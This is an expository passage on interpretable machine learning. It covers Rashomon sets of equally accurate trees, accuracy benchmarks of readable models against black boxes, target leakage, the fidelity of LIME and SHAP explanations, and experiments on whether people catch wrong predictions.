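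A feature's importance can vary widely among models that predict almost equally well. Suppose *y* is *x₁* + *x₂* plus noise with variance 1, and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The best model weights them equally, and shuffling *x₁* raises its squared error by 2. The model 2*x₂* leaves out *x₁*, and its error is only 2% higher than the best. The model 2*x₁* has the same error as 2*x₂*, but shuffling *x₁* raises it by about 8. So among models within 2% of the best, the importance of *x₁* ranges from 0 to about 8, and so does that of *x₂*. A minimum of zero means that a good model can leave out that feature, but no good model here can leave out both.

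For trees, nobody could calculate such ranges exactly until there was a way to list all the good trees. With ten yes/no features and a maximum depth of four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Xin and colleagues produced the first complete lists of good sparse trees on real data. They score each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, and keep every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best score.

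Their program builds trees piece by piece. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already make too many errors, every completion of that tree will too, so the program discards them all at once. It can rule out more trees when cases have identical features but different outcomes, because no tree can classify all of those cases correctly. The program also stores subtrees with the same score together, which saves a lot of memory.

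On the COMPAS re-arrest data, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a limit of 15% above the best score, the set contained about 10¹² trees. That is too many to store as a plain list, so the program draws random samples from the set. The count depends heavily on the limit. If the best score were 0.36, for example, a 15% limit would admit scores up to 0.414, more than five percentage points higher.

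A set of a trillion trees also contains duplicates, because differently shaped trees can make the same predictions for every input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn that duplicates make feature importance across the set inaccurate. Duplicates distort the average, because a function is counted once for every tree that represents it. They don't affect the lowest and highest permutation importance, because equivalent trees always have the same permutation importance.

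Generalized additive models with different curves can also predict about equally well. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained explainable boosting machines to predict demand for rental bikes under 92 settings. Some models left out wind speed or the day of the week, some had more detailed curves, and in some the effect of temperature could not change direction. Their accuracy was comparable, so it gave little reason to prefer one set of curves to another.

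### Choosing a model from the set

One response to having many equally accurate models is to distrust any single explanation. If a lender uses a decision tree and refuses an applicant for lack of savings, another tree that doesn't use savings could be just as accurate. The path through the lender's tree still correctly explains why the applicant was refused. But it is much weaker evidence than it seems that people without savings tend not to repay, because the data support other trees about as well.

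Xin and colleagues see an advantage in having many trees that are about equally accurate, because a user can look for one that is also fair, easy to calculate or consistent with what experts know, instead of accepting whichever tree the algorithm returns. For example, a lender whose tree approves people in arrears, against its own policy, could search the set for a tree that never does.

Searching among the most accurate models works well for requirements, because a checker can test each candidate against a rule that doesn't depend on the data. But those models may not include a suitable one. In Kumar's earthquake study, every model with monotone constraints was less accurate than every model without them, so a search limited to the most accurate models would have found none of the constrained ones.

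People may also want different models. In an online experiment with 108 participants, Rosenberger and colleagues used an algorithm to learn from each person in one group which version of the bike model suited them. Members of this group ended up with different versions. Their insights were similar in quality to those of a group whose models were not personalised, and they reported a similarly good understanding. The personalisation process did not test whether the curves a person preferred were closer to the truth about bike rentals.

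If an expert picks the one tree in a large set that agrees with medical knowledge, its agreement is no longer evidence for that knowledge, because the expert selected the tree for agreeing. The same search might have found a tree to suit someone with the opposite view. For a claim about the world, it is more informative to look at what all the good models have in common, such as a feature they all need to predict well. For an individual loan applicant, a checker can count how many of the good trees would approve the loan. If the trees split evenly, the data don't settle the case, even if the chosen tree shows a clear path to a decision. If they all agree, the decision doesn't depend on which of them was chosen, although they may all share an error that comes from the data.

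## Benchmarks against black-box models: accuracy and explanations

Someone choosing from a Rashomon set compares readable models only with each other, but a lender could also use a black box. If the black box were much more accurate, a lender who chose a readable model would get more wrong predictions in exchange for arithmetic that anyone could check.

For years people argued in general terms about whether interpretable models had to be less accurate. Many developers assumed that accurate models had to be complicated, and Rudin denied in 2018 that this was generally true of structured data. Those claims are now mostly of historical interest. They often treated interpretable models as a single group, although a six-leaf tree and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) differ greatly in accuracy and in how hard they are to read. They also predate the pretrained models that now compete on tabular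 data.

### How much accuracy each kind of model gives up

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case where the outcome happened than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1.

*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compared several models on six public data sets and averaged the AUC over 1,000 random splits into training and test cases.

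| Data set | Logistic regression | FlagGAM | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Census income | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

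XGBoost beat the other four models on every data set. On average, logistic regression scored 0.033 lower and the EBM 0.012 lower. The gaps were widest on the German credit data, where XGBoost correctly ranked about 82 of every 100 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, the EBM 79 and logistic regression 76. Black-box models did not always score higher, since the EBM beat the random forest on four of the six data sets. This EBM used only single-feature curves, which makes it easier to read than a version with two-feature terms.

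FlagGAM, Zhao and Welsch's own model, is even easier to read. For each numerical feature, it keeps at most one low and one high cut-off and gives each a weight, so a person can read it as a list of warning signs. On data about patients with a liver disease, one rule flagged those with at least 5.94 mg of bilirubin per decilitre of blood. Of these, 58% had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35% of all patients. The normal limit is 1.2 mg per decilitre, and Zhao and Welsch warn that the model's cut-offs are not diagnostic thresholds. FlagGAM's accuracy fell between that of logistic regression and the EBM on all six data sets.

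On some data, the simplest models fall much further behind black-box models in accuracy. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured macro F1, which is the average of the scores for each class and ranges from 0 to 1. Each class's score combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model finds.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
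|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.942 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.974 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 0.638 |

On German credit, logistic regression beat the random forest and came close to XGBoost. On the last three data sets, which have more than two classes, it was nearly useless. A linear model gives each feature the same effect in every case. That may suit a credit score, but in a car rating, a low price may not make up for poor safety. A tree can let the effect of one feature depend on another, and it did much better on the car and forest data, though it still fell well short on the gesture data. But the forest data contain 581,012 cases, and a tree that fits them well may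 have far more leaves than anyone could read.

Elhadri and colleagues propose a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum of learned features. A separate program labels each feature with a short rule, such as "capital gain above 34,569". The network scored 0.634 on gestures, almost level with XGBoost. They call it fully interpretable, but a forest-cover decision uses 115 active features on average, and the rules only approximate the features they label. In the spam filter, each of the five rules covered between 31% and 56% of the training messages that strongly activated its feature. Recalculating a prediction from the rules could therefore give a different answer from the network's.

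### Optimal trees and other readable models

Part of a small tree's disadvantage could come from the way programs usually train it. The standard greedy algorithm picks one test at a time, and the best first test may not belong to the best tree. In the earlier example of a disease that strikes people who have exactly one of two gene variants, neither variant on its own separates the sick from the healthy, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either as a test.

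GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) instead scores whole trees. The score is the error rate plus a penalty per leaf, as in Xin and colleagues' program for listing good trees, and lower is better. With a penalty of 0.01, a single leaf scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 on the gene data. A tree that tests one variant has two leaves and the same error rate, so it scores 0.52. A tree that tests both has four leaves and no errors, so it scores 0.04. GOSDT finds this tree because it searches until it can prove that no other tree scores better. The proof covers only the training cases, so another tree may still predict new cases better.

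*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) tested GOSDT in a much broader comparison of nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for predicting one of two classes, with some methods in both groups. It used 216 real data sets, 137 with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. The researchers tuned every method separately for each data set and limited ordinary trees to a depth of six. They compared readable models only with each other, not with any black box.

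The models ranked in a clear order for numerical outcomes, with EBMs first. The next group was symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, a GAM built from neural networks, and a linear model with squared and multiplied features. Ordinary trees and plain linear models ranked lower. The order also varied predictably with the data. For example, linear models did badly when relationships were curved.

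For two-class outcomes, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) had a slight lead, one simple probabilistic method did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. A data set's size, balance and other properties almost never predicted which method would do best, so a lender who wants a readable yes/no model has to try several.

GOSDT's trees were slightly less accurate than greedy trees but had far fewer nodes, and GOSDT needed about 100 times as much training. It was also sensitive to imbalanced classes, probably because it penalizes each leaf. If 3% of borrowers default and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of all predictions, which is equal in number to a third of all defaults.

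These results don't justify using an EBM's accuracy to defend small trees. An EBM's calculation is exact, but it can involve reading and adding up dozens of curves, more than most people could keep in mind. A serious breach can also be hidden in the sum, as in Kumar's earthquake study.

### GAMs against neural networks

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviews 143 papers that tried both a generalised additive model (GAM) and a neural network on the same real tabular data, 430 data sets in total. According to the papers' own conclusions, the neural network was better on 27% of the data sets, the GAM was better on 19%, and the two were equal on 9%. There was no clear verdict for the other 46%, often because the paper was written to promote a third model.

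Doohan and colleagues then reanalysed the reported scores. For each data set, they took the logarithm of the GAM's error divided by the network's, so that zero means a tie, and accounted for the similarity of results from the same paper. For their baseline case, a small engineering data set in 2011 with few features and a small network, the estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.28. This means the GAM's error was an estimated 12% above the network's, with uncertainty ranging from about 36% below to 93% above. In older papers that reported AUC, GAMs did better on small data sets and networks did slightly better on large ones, but both differences had faded by about 2017.

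The results varied widely between papers. For AUC, 97% of the variation left unexplained by the data sets' recorded properties was between papers rather than between data sets in the same paper. How each team prepared its data and tuned its models may therefore matter more than which of the two types of model it used, but most papers reported too little detail to check this.

Finding no consistent winner also doesn't show that the two perform equally well. Many of the networks were tiny. Among those whose size the papers reported, the median had 21 parameters outside the input layer, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer. The search for papers ended in November 2024, so the review doesn't compare GAMs with the strongest black boxes of 2026.

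### Models that arrive already trained

Those include *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. TabPFN, the first well-known one, learned from millions of synthetic data sets. Given a table of past cases with their outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that the original TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 past cases, while version 2.5 handles up to 50,000 and matches complex combinations of models that take four hours to tune. The paper also describes these networks as fundamentally opaque.

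One approach makes the last step of a neural network's prediction readable. The network still compares the new case with past ones, but then predicts a weighted average of their outcomes. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third defaulted, the predicted chance of repayment is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. On 55 benchmark data sets, this version performed about as well as existing foundation models. A loan officer could look up the three borrowers and redo the average. But the weights come from a calculation that nobody can follow, so the officer could not check why those three borrowers count as similar.

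### Target leakage in heart-attack screening

All these comparisons assume that a model could properly use the features. *Target leakage* occurs when a feature is a consequence of the outcome, or when nobody would know its value when the prediction is made. Zhao and Welsch avoided one case by removing the length of the phone call from the bank marketing data, which the bank knows only after the call.

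*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of leakage with that of model choice. It uses a 2022 US health survey of 442,067 respondents, 5.7% of whom said a doctor had ever diagnosed them with a heart attack. Dozens of earlier studies of this survey reported AUCs near 0.89, but their features usually included a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, both of which often follow from a heart attack or the investigation of one.

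They trained ten models with and without these features, then removed more. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | All 39 features | Without heart diagnosis and chest scan | Also without past stroke | 15 features from self-report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8326 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8354 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8353 | 0.8223 |
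| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8309 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8359 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two features lowered the scores of all ten models by about 0.05. The best and worst models were then 0.0045 apart, so removing the features made about eleven times as much difference as the choice of model. The EBM scored at most 0.005 below any other model, which met the standard Bin Tareaf and colleagues had set in advance. It also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL, a foundation model that can take hundreds of thousands of past cases, took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. When the researchers applied all ten models unchanged to the 2023 survey, no model's score fell by more than 0.0016.

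This is strong evidence that an EBM can match a black box on data of this kind. It doesn't show whether a small tree can, because the researchers did not test a single decision tree. Their logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best model, but it was not a small model, with 37 features. TabPFN v2 was also at a disadvantage because it used only samples of 10,000 cases at a time.

A readable model probably would not have made the leakage easier to detect. A list of the features is enough to raise the suspicion, and a black box has such a list too. An EBM would also show that the prediction depends heavily on angina, but that would probably reassure a reader, because angina and heart attacks do go together. LIME exposed the fault in a newsgroup classifier by showing that it relied on the word "Posting", which was an absurd reason. Here the reason is medically sensible, and the fault lies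 in when the diagnosis was made, which no curve or coefficient shows.

The same study found that readability made a fairness repair easier to inspect but no more effective. At a single cut-off, the EBM detected 89% of men's past heart attacks but only 75% of women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap. Deleting the EBM's sex terms still left a gap of about four percentage points because other features carry information about sex. An EBM also allows edits such as halving those terms and adding a separate adjustment for each sex, and edits with such an adjustment reduced the gap to one point. Using separate cut-offs for men and women also reduced XGBoost's gap to one point.

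### How closely LIME and SHAP recover a known answer

There is little reason to accept an approximate explanation of a black box that is no more accurate than an interpretable model. If the black box is more accurate, the quality of the explanation matters. Nobody knows the right explanation for most black boxes, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested explanation methods on an explainable boosting machine (EBM), whose feature importances they could calculate exactly.

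They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used. A score of 0.63 means that about 125 of the 666 pairs among the 37 features are in the wrong order. LIME's top ten features included only about six of the true top ten.

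A version of SHAP designed for trees scored 0.88 on a different test, which compared its explanation of XGBoost with the importances in the EBM. The two models may rely on features to different degrees, so the missing 0.12 could come from that difference rather than from an error in the explanation.

LIME may have scored low partly because the researchers had to code categories as whole numbers for it. LIME also estimates how the prediction changes near a case, while an EBM's importances measure the typical size of each feature's contribution, so even a perfect estimate of the local slope could produce a different ranking. Still, someone who reads LIME's top ten as the features the model relies on most will be wrong about roughly four of them.

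### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

A different test is to set the model aside and predict from its explanation alone. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reason that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, it should contain enough information to rebuild the predictions.

In the loan table, for example, if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average over the eight kinds of applicant is 0.625. The average is 1 among the four with savings and 0.25 among the four without, so having savings adds 0.375 and lacking them subtracts 0.375. By the same calculation, an adequate income or a clean record each adds 0.125, and a low income or arrears each subtracts 0.125. These adjustments are *partial dependence* curves, with only two points each because the features are yes/no.

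The applicant in the third row has an adequate income, no savings and no arrears, so the rebuilt score is 0.625 − 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5. The lender's tree approves this person, but the rebuilt score is halfway between rejection and approval. Over all eight applicants, the rebuilt scores account for 73% of the variation in the real decisions. The rest is missing because income and arrears matter only for people without savings, and no sum of separate effects can express that. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the features are independent, as here, no other set of single-feature curves does better.

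The test covered random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real data sets. For SHAP and LIME, each feature's attributions were plotted against its values and smoothed into a curve, and the curves were added up to form a predictor. On held-out cases, the SHAP predictor reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's output, compared with 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve made the predictor worse than always guessing the average, which confirms that the score depends on the content of the explanation.

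They also checked the rebuilt predictors against the true outcomes in the classification data.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM trained directly on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes. A user who keeps the black box gets the highest accuracy, and the SHAP curves carry nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM does. They add that the results can't settle the debate, because it also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions.

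The accuracy gap of 0.017 is real and similar in size to the EBM's in Zhao and Welsch's comparison. The second half of the argument is weaker, because an AUC of 0.895 shows that the SHAP curves describe the outcome well, while someone verifying a prediction needs them to describe the black box. They miss a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, including whatever lets it beat the GAM. When the black box departs from the sum of the curves, the reader sees a plausible explanation of a prediction that the model made for other reasons. A GAM's curves are slightly more accurate than the SHAP predictor and reproduce the GAM's own predictions completely. The user therefore has to choose between the black box's slightly higher accuracy and the GAM's exact explanation.

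The choice of data also affects the results. Selbæk and Hammer left out data sets made up mostly of yes/no features, including German credit, because their test can't distinguish between the methods on such data. They also left out a data set on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this second exclusion removed a real example of the failure their theory predicts.

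The study also shows that some reassuring checks prove little. For any single case, SHAP's shares add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average. If that difference is 0.4, an auditor can confirm that shares of 0.3 and 0.1 add up correctly, but any invented pair with the same total would also pass. The popular software for LIME can mislead in a different way. For numerical predictions, it stores two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs, and a programmer who picks the more obvious copy gets every effect backwards.

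An auditor also cannot simply rely on a published score for the quality of an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether six such scores, including their own, rated the intact version better. Three did so more than 95% of the time. One usually rated an explanation with shuffled values above the original, and two that reward concentrated explanations rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time.

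Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tried to make a black-box model's attributions checkable by modifying the model. An auditor can test an attribution by blanking out the features it marks as unimportant and checking whether the prediction stays the same. If an ordinary model's prediction changes, the attribution may be wrong, or the model may be reacting badly to blanked-out inputs, which it never saw in training. Their method, verifiability tuning, adjusts a trained model so that its predictions stay the same when an auditor blanks out the unimportant features, which makes the test trustworthy. But the attribution describes the adjusted model, so it counts as verified for real decisions only if the owner uses that model in place of the original. Even then, it identifies which features matter without showing how the model combines them.

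### Where the comparison stops

Everything so far concerns tables in which each column means something on its own. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, explain why readable models perform well on such tables. The columns have no natural order, so a model that treats each one separately loses little. In a photograph, a single pixel means almost nothing, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. Neither a tree that tests one pixel at a time nor a linear model with one weight per pixel has a practical way to recognise a face wherever it appears. Seet and colleagues conclude that decision trees cannot outperform neural networks on images and language, though they base this on this kind of argument rather than on measurements.

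A developer could use a neural network to turn a photograph into a few named features and then apply a small decision tree to them. The tree would be readable, but the network's calculation of the features would not be, which is the problem Lipton raised about opaque features.

Reading a neural network is much harder than reading a tree. Seet and colleagues point to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A single neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts and nobody can assign it one clear role, so attempts to trace a concept to one specific part of a network usually fail. For images and text, the practical alternatives to a black box are therefore other black boxes or partial explanations, and the small accuracy gaps in the tables above don't apply.

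### What an average cannot show about one prediction

Two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about many individual cases, as the savings and home-ownership trees do. The heart-attack study may contain another example. The EBM and TabICL had almost the same AUC, but the EBM's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, compared with about 0.99 for the tree-based models. Some of that difference probably comes from training, because the researchers gave the rare heart-attack cases extra weight in the EBM and the tree-based models but not in the foundation models.

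The extra weight also made the predicted risks far too high, which AUC doesn't measure because it depends only on the order of the scores. Among people with similar predictions, the weighted models' predicted risks differed from the actual rate of heart attacks by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, although fewer than 6% of the population had had one. Training the EBM without the weights cut the error to 0.3 points. Someone checking the weighted EBM's prediction for one person could have confirmed every term in the sum and still ended up with a badly wrong risk.

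Averages also combine groups for whom a model works very differently. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried a method that answers "yes", "no" or "either", set so that the answer includes the truth for 90% of people overall. With the EBM, the answer included the truth for 99% of people under 40 but only 82% of those aged 60 or over. More than half of the older group got "either", which can't be wrong. When an older person got a definite answer, it was wrong 44% of the time. Setting the method separately by age and sex restored the 90% in every group, but 71% of the older group then got "either". Even then, a woman of 70 who gets a definite answer can't tell from the 90% whether it is wrong.

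## Experiments on whether people catch wrong predictions

A lender that uses a readable model may keep a loan officer who can overrule it. The important measure is then the combined accuracy of the officer and the model, which depends on whether the officer can tell the model's wrong predictions from its right ones. Rudin argues that errors are easier to find in a readable model, which is partly a claim about people like this officer. Researchers can test this claim by giving two groups the same predictions, showing only one group how the model calculated them, and comparing how well each group corrects the mistakes.

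### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment so they could not change them to fit the results.

Participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other kept those coefficients and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients (an open model) and others saw only the predictions (a black box). Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded price for every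 apartment but one, so differences between these groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price.

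On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the open two-feature model were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions (*t* = −12.06). The *t* statistic is the difference between groups divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be chance. But these people followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box (*t* = 0.67). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large effect is unlikely. Following the model more closely would have made people's estimates more accurate, because their own estimates were worse than its predictions, though much better than those of people without a model.

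On apartment 12, people with an open model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did (*p* = 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a thousand if openness made no difference). Apartment 12 was invented and had no true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one. The results for apartment 11 are harder to interpret, because all the groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts, yet people with an open model ended up further from the real price. People with no model came closest to the real price.

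Participants therefore relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments and too much for strange ones. Researchers call these mistakes *under-reliance* and *over-reliance*.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people given the open eight-feature model were worst at guessing its predictions, followed it least closely, and made the least accurate estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the hypotheses they had set out to test.

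### Guessing first, and flagging the unusual case

The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate all twelve prices before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's prediction beside their first estimate, and gave a final one. The researchers used the two estimates to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

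Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its price scores 1. A person who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million scores 0.5. The average score did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (*p* = 0.205). Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

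This time, people with an open model corrected its predictions for the two strange apartments about as well as people with a black box did. Estimating first may have made them look carefully at each apartment before they saw any coefficients. But the researchers did not randomly assign who estimated first. They also shortened the practice phase and no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, and either change could explain the result.

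In an earlier pilot, people saw the model's prediction for each apartment before they estimated the price of the next one. Those with the open two-feature model soon gave first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the coefficients and were using them to price apartments. This saves effort when the model is right, but someone who has learned its rule no longer has an independent opinion to check it against.

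The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether open models make people overlook unusual cases. Everyone used the two-feature model, either open or as a black box. About half of each group saw a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One such apartment was the 726-square-foot one described earlier, and the other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

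| Experiment | What was new | Did people with an open model correct the 726-square-foot apartment less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | yes (*p* = 0.003) |
| 2 | prices divided by ten | yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference (*p* = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | no guessing of the model's prediction | yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | a message about the unusual layout | no significant difference (*p* = 0.996) |

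For the smaller apartment, the warning cut the *t* statistic for openness from −3.51 to −1.64. The second value is not statistically significant, but some of the effect may have remained.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the results to information overload, in which people who are busy with coefficients miss the odd layout. The warning's success and the poor result for the open eight-feature model both fit this explanation. However, two coefficients are not much information. The arithmetic may also have made a bad price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each is some reason for the price and a black box provides none. A warning would help in that case too, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

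The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy, and every experiment used the same kind of model and the same task. The evidence is strong under these conditions, because the effect appeared in three large samples.

### How well people read tables, rules and trees

Openness did help people predict what the model would do, which Lipton calls simulatability. How much it helps depends on the form of the model. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared these three forms on a credit-scoring task. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the outcome of each, like the eight-row loan table. According to Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, users preferred tables and were more accurate with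 them. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, so the best form may depend on the task.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to measure how long people take to use a set of rules. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length and structure. They recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and said whether changing one fact would change the answer.

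Longer rule sets took longer to use, but some kinds of complexity cost far more time than others.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | about 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | about 2 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 seconds |
| Giving the concepts names and defining them separately | 8 to 13 seconds |

Naming a concept and reusing the name slowed people down, perhaps because they had to look in two places, although it is good style in programming. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may be why the difficulty affected their response times instead. These results suggest that counting a tree's nodes or a model's weights is a rough guide to how hard it is to read, because a few unfamiliar features could slow a reader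 down more than several extra lines.

People took 4 to 16 seconds longer on average to check a recommendation than to work one out. The check involved two recommended items, which may account for some of the extra time. People were least accurate on what-if questions, such as whether an applicant would still get the loan with arrears. Contrastive explanations answer such questions, and someone checking a policy needs to answer them too. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the rules, so even someone with a perfect score would have confirmed only claims about the model.

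### Comparing readable models and black boxes

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 168 people who worked in primary and secondary education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree or a linear model, and one black box, with or without SHAP. Everyone also received a description of the model that included its overall feature importances.

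For each model, participants tried to predict its output for one case and name its most important feature. Readable models had no significant advantage on either task, and people in both groups found them more confusing than the black boxes. With trees, people were worst at naming the most important feature. Many chose the feature at the root or one at the bottom of the diagram, even though they had the correct ranking.

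That mistake is understandable, because the feature at the root can rank low in importance, as arrears do in the lender's tree. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question confused some people, because it was about the whole model but came with only one case.

More surprisingly, people did best at anticipating predictions when they had a black box. Anyone who follows a tree's path correctly gets the prediction right, whereas participants with a black box could use only the list of important features and common sense. That may have been enough, since a student with several past failures will probably fail again. But someone who can guess the model's predictions for ordinary students this way may still miss cases where the model departs from common sense.

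About a third of the responses indicated confusion. Among people in education, those who felt confused were much worse at anticipating predictions, except with the black box that had no SHAP explanation. People who were not confused did better overall, and Bell and colleagues think the extra information helped them. Averaging over both groups can therefore hide a benefit for people who understand the display.

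### When an explanation lets someone check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer.

Their standard for improvement is *complementary performance*, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. This is stricter than requiring people to do better when they see an explanation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 60%. Anything that makes the person follow the model more often, even a meaningless explanation, will probably raise the person's accuracy. For a joint score above 90%, the person would have to correct more of the model's errors than they added.

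The main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and highlights one. Finding a route may take a long search, but tracing the highlighted one takes seconds. If it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. If it does, the person knows that the explanation is wrong but still has to search for a route to find out whether the maze has a solution. Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to a *certificate* in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check.

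Even an AI that is usually wrong can help someone who can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who solves 80% of problems alone and has an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise a right answer, they accept the AI's right answers and work alone on the other problems, so their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Feature importance rarely lets a person verify a prediction. A model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when it highlights the enthusiastic opening of a film review that ends by calling the film terrible. A person may also reject a correct prediction because the model reached it for a bad reason. Fok and Weld allow exceptions when the fault is obvious, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.

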